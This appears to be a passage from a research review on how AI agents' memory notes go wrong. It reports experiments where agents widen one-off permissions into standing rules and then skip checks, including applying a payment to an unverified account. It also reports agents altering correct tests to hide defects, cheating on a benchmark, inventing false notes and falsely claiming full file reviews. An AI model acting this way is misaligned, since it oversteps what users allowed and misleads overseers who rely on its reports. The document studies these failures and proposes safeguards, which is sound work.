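In one example, Sonnet 4.6 asked before deleting some benchmark results, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. It then noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note. This example was selected, but the averages show that it isn't an outlier.

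The agents applied the permission more broadly than obedience can easily explain. They learned it only from coding, yet they acted on it about as often when cancelling a care visit or handling someone's immigration papers. The request was to stop asking questions, but they also skipped checks that would have interrupted nobody. Sonnet 4.6 did so in about two thirds of the coding scenarios where no user was available.

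A variant of the experiment largely rules out the users' broad phrasing as the explanation for these standing rules. In it, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", where "here" limits the request to the current task, but only 32 of 575 notes kept that limit. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51–72% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13–28%.

### Kindness and rigour

In the second experiment, the user wanted comfort or strict feedback. Some users described a painful event, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism would hurt. Others described a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and were tired of reassurance. Each Claude model wrote ten notes of each kind. Fresh sessions then judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written. Some of the clearest changes, in percentages of responses, were:

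| User's earlier request | Later behaviour | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 55 |
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 53 | 84 |
| Kindness | Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Opus 4.7 | 16 | 22 |
| Kindness | Misses a fallacy in the user's argument | Fable 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Rigour | Finds a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | 1 | 60 |
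| Rigour | Prefers the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55 | 24 |

Grades for olympiad proofs moved in opposite directions too. Notes about kindness led Opus 4.8 to mark flawed proofs 0.11 of a grade higher on a four-grade scale, and notes about rigour led it to mark strong proofs 0.21 of a grade lower. The shifts are small, but no other model had to judge the proofs to measure them, because the benchmark supplies reference grades.

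The opposite results rule out the simple explanation that any extra text in memory makes a model a worse judge in the same way, and they suggest that the content of the notes matters. About 92% of the notes on rigour contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of those on kindness, and the notes on rigour had more consistent effects. They shifted judgements significantly against the user in all 15 comparisons of arguments, poems and strong proofs. The notes on kindness shifted judgements significantly in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons.

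Applying a preference too broadly explains the kindness results better than the rigour results. A person who asks for comfort after an exam hasn't asked for leniency about an unrelated calculation, but a person who wants strict feedback probably wants it on the next argument too. In the rigour cases, the agent's mistake was to invent flaws, which nobody had asked for in any context. It may have applied the preference where it belonged, but too strongly.

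### Repairing tests that were right

In the third experiment, agents learned a procedure by repairing failed tests for small functions copied from an outside library. The code was correct, but an old test failed because the supplier had deliberately changed the code's behaviour. The agent couldn't edit the code, and the proper repair was to update the test. Each agent did up to 15 such repairs and maintained one note throughout.

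Then the researchers reversed the situation. In 50 new cases, the test was right and the code was broken. For example, a permission check gave an unknown role the administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The percentages of episodes in which the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect were:

| Model | No memory | Transcripts of 10 repairs | Note after 1 repair | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
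|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 99.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 54.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Both Sonnet models hid more than half of the defects after a single legitimate repair. The rate didn't always rise with more repairs. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of the defects after ten repairs and 18% after fifteen. Each figure is based on only six notes, so one or two unusual notes could account for that difference.

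When the agents hid a defect, they usually repeated the repair they had learned. In 79% of the altered tests, they replaced the expected result with the faulty one. In the permission example, the new test passed only if an unknown role could delete things, so fixing the code later would have made the test fail. The original repairs were justified because the library's history recorded an intentional change. A note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" omits that reason, so it provides no way to tell an outdated test from a correct one.

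The procedure also affected results on ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The prompt forbids changing the tests. After ten legitimate repairs, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

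The results for Fable 5, the strongest model, need careful reading because the benchmark counts a run as honest if it reaches a limit of 300 messages, and memory changed how often that happened. Among finished runs, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's from 60% to 95%. Counting only finished runs also introduces bias, because cheating is a quick way to finish. In the test of broken code, a safety filter ended 39% of the Fable 5 sessions that had notes, and those sessions counted as honest. Fable 5 still looks much less susceptible than the other models, but not immune.

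In one run, Opus 4.8 at first respected the limits of its notes but later ignored them. It first said that the task was about Django, a web framework, and not the small repository in its notes. After its honest answer failed the benchmark, it decided that the task matched its usual pattern exactly and changed the test.

### How much of the widening happens in writing

Liang and colleagues also compared the scope of 599 permission notes with that of the original instructions. A model rated both on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people (level 4). It rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. The median rating was level 1 for the instructions and level 3 for the notes. Two other models repeated the ratings, and both were within one level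 of the first model on at least 94% of notes.

This comes close to measuring directional error in writing, because each shift has a direction and a known starting level. But the starting level is near the bottom of the scale, so notes have more room to become broader than narrower. If a model ignored a level 1 instruction and chose one of the five levels at random, the note would be broader 60% of the time, and the average shift would be one level broader. The observed figures are well above both, so the limits of the scale can't explain them.

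The audit doesn't show what happens to broad instructions. A model that recorded every permission at level 3, whatever the user had said, would broaden narrow permissions but make a level 4 permission narrower. The agents also had a reason to write general notes, because their instructions were to keep a note about the user that would help in future sessions, and an expired permission wouldn't help.

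A note's wording was a poor guide to the harm it did. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, and notes at level 4 in 86%. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models did. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% of the Claude models' notes. Even so, its notes made unsafe actions more frequent in every set of scenarios, and after ten test repairs they raised the rate at which it hid defects from 36% to 96%.

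Wording does matter to some extent. When the memory file already contained about 2,300 characters on unrelated interests, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The rules it still wrote were about as harmful as before. A simple statement that the user never wants to confirm anything may therefore be worse than a record of one occasion, even if finer differences in scope have little effect.

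On tasks with a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often when working from notes as from transcripts. In 47 other scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. There, transcripts were no longer safer than notes for three of the five Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either. Even accurate records can therefore lead an agent to act unsafely. The researchers don't know why batches differ from single items.

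Where notes do more harm than transcripts, loss of scope is only one possible reason. A transcript is also longer and shows the agent pausing to ask about a trivial file, while a note briefly states what the user wants. The missing comparison is a short note with the right scope, such as "on 3 March the user waived confirmation for deleting one to-do file". If agents behaved well with that note, the problem would lie mainly in what they write. If they still skipped checks, better notes wouldn't be enough, and the results for narrow notes suggest they might.

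Other research finds that condensed memory can do more harm than the original conversation. *Recalling Too Well* compares three memory systems with plain chat history. On scientific questions, models using the memory systems were two to four times as likely to defer to the user's mistaken beliefs as models given the chat history.

### Passing remarks that become traits

An agent can store a general rule about a user even when the user has given no instruction. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models help a user with an everyday task, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. The user mentioned that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote notes for future conversations.

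Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna 99% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 78%. When the user made no such remark, similar statements appeared in at most 5% of notes. In one note, GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily" and advised gentle, reassuring language. It left out the garage and the fact that the information came from one comment.

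These notes are less clearly wrong than the permission notes. The user had described themselves in general terms, and the prompt asked for "lasting facts about the user", so recording the remark was reasonable. A careful note would still have kept the source, so that the agent in a later session could tell a casual complaint from a settled trait.

The models almost always stored the trait, but only one clearly acted on it in later answers. Cahyono asked questions whose answers needed to include an important fact or warning. Four of the five models left out something important 5 to 14 percentage points more often than in sessions that had only basic facts about the user. But an earlier chat can have this effect even if the user says nothing about themselves. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 points.

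Inferences about users can also pile up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, had models update a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. One profile listed an "urban professional lifestyle" from the second round and still listed it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. This was a pilot with two invented users, and the prompt told models to keep earlier attributes, so the growth means little, but the failure to remove an attribute the user had contradicted is more informative.

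Combining several accurate records can produce a rule that none of them supports. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes an office assistant that handled two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 and the other £25,000. Its memory system condensed the two offers into a general range for European staff. When a third employee, whom neither email mentioned, asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

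### What the experiments leave open

*The Memory Trap* provides strong evidence that widening can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It uses scripted first conversations and later scenarios designed to fall outside the scope of the notes. An agent that mostly repeats similar chores would meet fewer such situations. Five of the six models come from one company, and they differ so much that an average would mean little.

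The histories were also short, and every later session received the whole memory. A deployed agent may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few. Retrieving only a few could protect it, because a note about deleting a to-do file might not come up when the agent handles a payment. But this does not protect the agent from general rules in a file it reads at the start of every session.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide some evidence from longer histories. On OpenClaw and a similar platform, they gave agents a stored note about a routine job, such as a health check. An agent that followed the note carelessly would reveal passwords. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless, unrelated work to the memory. Violations became more common as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and no agent flagged the problem. The extra memory may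 have diluted the agents' attention to safety or made handling passwords seem normal, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Safeguards

Liang and colleagues propose several safeguards in an appendix but tested none of them. One is to train models to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. The operations agent's note would then include "test server", "3 March" and the administrator's name. This training addresses errors an agent makes when writing notes, but the harm from narrow notes shows that an agent can ignore such details when reading them.

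Another proposal is for the software around the model to ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. This is the more promising of the two because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets its own notes. It would bring back some of the interruptions that the user complained about, but only before irreversible actions. It also requires someone to be available, so it wouldn't have helped in the scenarios where the agent had to run a check itself. In those scenarios, the software would have to require the agent to run the check.

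The appendix also suggests training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high. It recommends judging any method by what agents do, not only by how their notes are worded. One test of this kind, in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), checks whether an agent notices that a relevant memory may not apply because the subject, the audience or a constraint has changed.

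Some memory systems already store conditions with each lesson. The note format in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* has a field for when a lesson applies and when it doesn't. DiscernMem, a system for teams of agents that Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, learns the conditions from experience. It gives each stored rule a list of situations in which to use it and another of situations in which to avoid it.

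After a task, DiscernMem runs the whole team again with only that rule in memory, then with no memory, and compares the scores. If the rule did harm even once in a situation it wasn't meant for, the system can add that situation to the list of those to avoid. It extends the list of permitted uses only after the rule has helped on several different tasks. When the lists conflict, the list of situations to avoid takes priority.

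With the small model Qwen3-4B, DiscernMem had the highest average score in three team designs. Its lead over the best competitor was 4.3 points in one design and less than 1 point in the other two. Hao and colleagues measured success at answering questions, writing code and planning, not safety. Like any method that tests lessons, DiscernMem needs a score that falls when a rule does harm. If the score measured only free disk space, DiscernMem could extend the operations agent's permission to more servers.

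### Which way widening pushes an agent

Agents can also write notes that are too narrow. *BenchTrace* (2026) describes a reflection from a text adventure that recorded particular rooms and directions, which were useless once the situation changed. An agent that makes this mistake fails to learn, or asks a question the user has already answered, but the mistake doesn't give it permission to do anything new.

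The design of memory systems discourages notes of that kind. Luo and colleagues describe the most advanced stage of agent memory as one that extracts wisdom "independent of context" from many runs. Designers want this because a rule that fits only one task saves no work on the next. This design goal and the audit of permission notes together give good reason to think that agents more often make a rule too broad than too narrow, at least when the original instruction was limited.

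An agent that consistently applies rules too broadly could still err in either direction, depending on which rule it widens. The same models became too lenient with notes about kindness and too harsh with notes about rigour. Permissions could work the same way. If the administrator had told the operations agent to ask before touching one fragile database, the agent might have started asking before every restart. This is a guess, because *The Memory Trap* doesn't test requests for more caution.

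If it is right, the direction depends on the mix of requests. Suppose each request moves an agent's readiness to act without checking by $w$, upwards if the user wants fewer checks and downwards if the user wants more. If a share $q$ of requests is for fewer checks, the average push per request is

$$b = qw - (1 - q)w = w(2q - 1)$$

If requests for more checks and requests for fewer are equally common, $b$ is zero and widening only makes agents differ from one another. If 90% of requests are for fewer checks, $b$ is $0.8w$, and agents with different users would tend to move in the same direction.

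The order of the requests may matter too. For both Sonnet models, one test repair was enough to create a harmful habit, so an agent's first few episodes could set its rules before it had met any exceptions. The uncorrected profiles in the pilot by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that order mattered less than content. They tested eight memory designs on fixed questions after different amounts of office work, then shuffled the order of the work. Violations still generally increased as memory grew, although shuffling every item greatly reduced them in one design that stores memories in a tree. Most of these violations involved using information in the wrong context, so the result may not apply to an agent that writes a rule early and uses it to interpret later events.

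Users are likely to ask an agent for fewer checks more often than for more, because most of its work is routine, and on routine work an unnecessary question annoys people while a skipped check usually does no harm. They are also likely to correct an agent sooner for asking too much than for asking too little. If the operations agent started asking before every restart, staff would complain within a day, and the agent would write a note about asking less. If it stopped asking altogether, nobody might object until it deleted something important. It could then overgeneralize from that loss too, and ask about everything until the complaints began again.

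## Recording things that did not happen

Suppose an operations agent tries to restart the mail server and gets only the message "restart failed". The cause was a brief network fault, but nothing in the transcript shows this. The agent records that the server rejects restarts during office hours. This statement is false, although nobody planted it, and it looks just like a note about something the agent saw.

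A confabulated memory is a false statement that an agent stores and then treats as fact in later sessions. Most other false statements a language model makes are lost when the session ends. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes errors confined to a single step from errors that spread and accumulate over many. A confabulated memory adds an event or a cause that the transcript doesn't contain, whereas an inflated self-grade misjudges an event that did happen.

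The false note about the mail server can gain support whether or not the next restart works. In the next session, the agent reads the note and waits until evening. By then the network has recovered, so the restart works and the rule seems right. If the restart fails again, the agent writes a second note with the first in context, and will probably give a similar explanation.

### The agent that looked for a tomato

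In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched for this cycle in old logs of Reflexion agents, which reflect after each failure. The logs cover 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

To find agents that had stopped learning, Dixit and colleagues measured how often a reflection nearly copied an earlier one. For a task with reflections $M = \{r_0, \dots, r_n\}$, the reflection repetition rate is

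$$\text{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

where $\text{sim}$ compares the wording of two texts and equals 1 if they are identical. If an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four nearly copy earlier ones, the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen from that point up.

Of the 50 tasks on which the agent failed at least once, 16 had frozen memory. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the task's object. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on this task discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt. On some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

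Tasks with frozen memory took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from how repetition is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection and can't have repeated itself. The measure also doesn't distinguish true reflections from false ones, since an agent that kept repeating a correct diagnosis would score just as high.

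Dixit and colleagues counted a reflection as confabulated if it did not name the target object. This is a rough proxy for whether the reflection is false. If the target is a mug, "I should have opened the fridge first" may be true without mentioning it, and a reflection that does mention the mug may still give a made-up reason for the failure. The tomato case is stronger evidence because the reflections name the wrong object.

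The count of exactly zero in 121 is also a reason for some caution. The analysis took the target objects' names from the task directory names, so it would show the same pattern if it had matched some logs to the wrong tasks. A mismatch would also explain how the agent eventually completed these tasks while its notes described different ones.

### Whether the false notes caused the failures

Frozen memory may just mean that a task is hard, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks for up to ten attempts each, wiping the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp. With its notes, it had needed seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 even without memory, and the researchers conclude that the model lacked the skill for them.

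That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the original logs. According to the solving times in the paper, the agent with frozen notes had completed 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, though the paper's summary gives the number as zero. Without memory it completed two. Either the rerun differed in some other way, such as using a later version of the model, or the notes helped more often than they hurt. The evidence that false notes cause failure is therefore limited to two tasks.

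GPT-4o-mini, a later model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same tasks. It still solved only two of the tasks, no more than GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved with no memory. It also made a new kind of mistake. In nine consecutive attempts at one task, it copied the numbered plans in its notes into the game as if they were commands.

### When the agent knows only that it failed

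Dixit and colleagues blame sparse feedback. In ALFWorld, the agent learns that it failed but not which step was wrong, so it has to supply the reason itself. For comparison, they looked at other tasks in the public Reflexion logs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that also gives little feedback, memory froze on 82% of the tasks with failures. The figure was 17% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result.

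The comparison fits the explanation, but shopping and programming differ in many ways besides feedback. Many of the WebShop notes were also uninformative but not false. In 121 of 218 frozen reflections, the agent described what had gone wrong, such as clicking the wrong item, but didn't identify the requirement it had missed.

In a more direct test, Dixit and colleagues kept the task but changed the feedback. They wrote a program that searches the transcript for repeated actions and for actions that got the response "Nothing happens". The program adds these to the reflection prompt, along with the task and an instruction that the model should not invent its own interpretation, so the model only has to work out why steps failed, not which ones did.

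On the 16 ALFWorld tasks, the share of reflections that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The first change means little, because the new prompt restates the task and asks for exact object names. The fall in repetition is more informative. The agent solved three of the tasks, including one that it had failed with its memory wiped. In the old logs of that task, it kept following a search route that fit a different room's layout.

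The same method helped less with programming. On four HumanEval problems with frozen memory, the average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two at the first attempt and wrote no reflections, which counted as a rate of zero. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The number of problems solved was two out of four both before and after the change.

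Better feedback can thus leave a model with less to guess. If the operations agent's log included "connection timed out", the agent would be less likely to guess a rule about office hours. But better feedback doesn't always stop a model from guessing in the same way.

Another approach is to have the model leave gaps in the note where it doesn't know what happened. The note-writing prompt in *RSIAgent* (2026), a system for agents that explore new environments, instructs the model to claim a cause only when the transcript supports it and otherwise to record its uncertainty. This works only if the model can tell when it is guessing. The prompt also forbids recording a failed task as a verified success.

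### How false entries survive

Once a false entry is in the record, later entries can copy it. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment on growing stores was discussed earlier, measured this copying. They planted the first errors themselves, so their results are about how false entries persist, not how agents invent them.

Each store began with ten entries about a made-up fact, such as a figure for a company that doesn't exist. In the main experiment, nine of the ten gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight entries at random, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the store. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with mostly false entries in the store, 39 with mostly true entries and eight in between.

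Let $f$ be the false share of a store with $n$ entries, and $\gamma$ the probability that the agent's next entry is false. A false entry raises $f$ by $(1-f)/(n+1)$ and a true one lowers it by $f/(n+1)$, so the expected change is

$$E[\Delta f] = \frac{\gamma - f}{n + 1}$$

If nine of ten entries are false and the agent copies the falsehood 80% of the time, the false share falls by about 0.009 on average. For four of the five models, the false share did fall on average at the start, yet most of their runs ended with mostly false entries. An average measured at the start can therefore wrongly predict the outcome when later errors depend on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for this, and the data refuted them.

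Two runs with the same model show that a small difference can lead to very different outcomes. In both, seven of the first eight retrieved entries were false. One agent answered correctly anyway and went on to write the truth in 148 of its 150 entries. The other copied the falsehood and repeated it 146 times.

More capable models also ended with mostly false stores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Prior knowledge gives a model some protection. When the test used real capital cities instead of invented figures, and models retrieved only false entries, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. Models lack this protection for facts about one company's servers or about what an administrator said, because no model learned them in training.

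Source labels cut the probability of copying a falsehood from 80% to 22% in one model but raised it from 31% to 58% in another. Such labels help only if they correlate with whether a record is true. A more useful label might distinguish what a tool returned from what the agent inferred. For the operations agent, "restart failed" would then be labeled as a tool result and the rule about office hours as an inference.

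The retrieval method matters too. Ranking entries by similarity to the question, as many deployed systems do, returned the same eight entries at every step and tended to preserve whichever majority, true or false, the store began with. In a smaller experiment with two models, this ranking cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% when one starting entry in ten was false. When nine in ten were false, every run ended mostly false.

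This kind of store never deletes anything, so the true entries can still be retrieved. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right answer about 18% of the time from a single retrieval, but at least one of eight separate retrievals led to the right answer about 69% of the time. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers disagree could therefore expose a false memory, as long as no rewrite has removed the true entries.

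### Checking entries before they enter the record

A system can also test an entry against its source before storing it. In the method of Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, a language model rates how well the source $c$ supports a proposed entry $m$, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The system averages $K$ ratings,

$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

and stores the entry only if the average reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. They tested the check on equal numbers of true and false entries, so half of the tested entries would be false without it. With Qwen2.5-32B as the model, the results in per cent were:

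| Source of the entries | False share after the check | True entries accepted | False entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2 | 100 | 1 |
| Long conversations | 34.1 | 58 | 30 |
| Chats about personal details | 36.7 | 93 | 54 |

The synthetic texts were short and unambiguous, and some of their false entries contradicted themselves. On real conversations, the check either rejected many true entries or accepted many false ones. The results also depended on the model. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of false entries for long conversations fell to 19.0%, and the check accepted 68% of true entries.

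The conversation tests were easier than deployment would be in one respect, because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into the store where the check looked for support. A deployed agent's store might contain an earlier invented fact, which the check could accept as support for a new one. That is how the consistency check in the experiment by Chen and colleagues protected a false majority. The operations agent's check should therefore read the original transcript and ignore older notes.

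All the false entries in these tests were true statements with an altered or contradictory detail, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. An invented cause is different because nothing in the transcript may contradict it. A strict checker would still reject the rule about office hours, since "restart failed" doesn't support it. But Zhang and Li warn that when a claim goes beyond the source, the model may accept it because it is plausible.

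### Invented work in current models

An early case of an agent inventing events in its own notes comes from a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run in 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* lists a notes tool among the things they gave it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the agent claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address, then promised to deliver orders wearing a blazer. On 1 April its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that the whole episode was a prank. The agent believed this explanation and so went back to normal.

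*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines more systematically what recent models tell users about their work. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared this report with the log of what the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

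Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table gives percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these, claimed a full review | Of these, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0 | 73.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0 | 9.8 | 65.9 |
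| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0 | 73.7 | 8.8 |
| All twelve | 67.9 | 52.8 | 27.5 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Handing parts of the job to other agents increased the number of files read, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

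Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The agents also wrote the reports for users rather than for their own records, though the reports could easily end up there. If the operations agent checked 30 of 40 backups and stored its report that all 40 were sound, it would have no reason to check the other ten in its next session.

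It is still unclear how often agents put such inventions in their own notes. Zhu and colleagues found 22% of bad lessons in self-reflection, but their count excluded errors that first appeared in the writing.

### Which way invention leans

In models from seven developers, the overclaims tend to present unfinished work as finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader who can't see the whole transcript may prefer a confident claim to an honest admission. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then added impossible tasks to its training and rewarded admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

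However, the benchmark could detect only overstatement. If an agent opened every file, the run counted as complete whatever the report claimed, so the benchmark would have missed an agent that understated its work. Such understatement is probably rare, but a fair measure of whether reports tend to overstate or understate would have to count it. Private notes may also overstate less than reports do, since an agent writing to a later session has no grader to impress. Researchers could test this by having an agent write both a report and a private note about the same run, then comparing each with the transcript.

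If a model fills gaps in its records with the causes it rates most plausible, copies of that model should tend to invent the same causes, so their errors would share a direction. None of these experiments tested this. The tomato reflections came from a single series of attempts, in which each note could influence the next, and Chen and colleagues chose the falsehoods in their study themselves.

A test would give many fresh sessions the same transcript of a failed restart with no stated cause. Suppose there are four possible causes, and a share $p_i$ of sessions names cause $i$. The probability that two sessions name the same cause is

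$$P(\text{same}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is 0.25 if the sessions are spread evenly over the four causes, and 0.73 if 85% name one cause and 5% name each of the other three. If the figure were high, running more copies of the agent would not average out the error.

Even a shared error need not affect what an agent favours. A thousand agents that wrongly blame office hours for failed restarts would all wait until evening, but they would be no more or less careful about permission. Invented approvals would matter more, because they would push agents towards acting without permission. If a transcript shows that the operations agent deleted some logs but not whether anyone had agreed to it, the agent might fill the gap with "the administrator approved this", which is plausible because most jobs that go ahead do have approval. Researchers could test for this by removing the administrator's reply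 from a set of transcripts, half of them approvals and half refusals, and counting how often agents invent each answer in their notes.

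## How losses compound when a record is rewritten

Suppose the operations agent tidies its notes every night. On the first night it has the transcript of 3 March and correctly records that it may delete old logs on the test server without asking. On the second night it has only that note, which it shortens to "may delete old logs without asking". After that it has only the shortened note, so it can't recover which server the administrator meant, however often it rewrites the note.

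Coding agents do something similar within a single session when they compact a nearly full context window into a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents work this way, and OpenAI's Codex displays a warning that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### Why a second summary can't restore what the first one lost

Let $X$ be a transcript, $Z_1$ a summary of it, and $A$ the answer to some later question. The mutual information $I(A;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, to memory: processing a text can't add information about the answer that the text didn't contain. If the agent then writes a second summary $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ alone, the theorem applies again:

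$$I(A;Z_2) \le I(A;Z_1) \le I(A;X)$$

This is an upper limit, not a forecast. A good summary may keep everything that later questions need, and the administrator may add new information by mentioning the test server again.

If each rewrite independently keeps a given detail with probability $r$, the detail survives $n$ rewrites with probability $r^n$. With $r = 0.99$ and one rewrite a night, the detail has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 nights and a 37% chance of surviving 100. If the agent instead keeps the transcript and writes each night's note from it, each note has a 99% chance of containing the detail, and a detail missing from one note can return in the next.

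*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* provides evidence for this difference. With all six models tested, a chain of eight agents that passed notes along got only about as far as a single agent did in four lives. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, the note recovered most of what the chain had lost. The limit on the note's length explained only part of the loss, and changing agents did not cause it.

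Rewriting can also alter the details it keeps. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, errors about when an event occurred, and whether it was planned or had already happened, became more common over successive rounds of consolidation. The writers' settings and the records also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

### Correct solutions that made a model worse

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation on error-free material. They used puzzles in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and writes a program to apply it. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions, had it condense them into general lessons, and then set it the same 19 puzzles with the lessons in its context.

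The model solved 18 of the 19 puzzles when it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, but only 10 (52.6%) when it updated its lessons after each puzzle, over ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but by these figures it is roughly the success rate.) Both methods used the same solutions, so the evidence can't explain the difference.

In a repeat with ten runs, the model again did better after one-pass consolidation (70.0% on average) than after streamed consolidation (55.8%), but the gap shrank from 42 points to 14. One-pass consolidation was therefore less safe than it first appeared. Part of the fall from 100% is probably a selection effect, since the puzzles were chosen because the model had solved them all, and some of those successes were likely luck.

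Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which it had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. The model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Choosing the puzzles this way inflates the first figure, but it can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%. After ten rounds, the model failed all ten runs on 13 of the puzzles.

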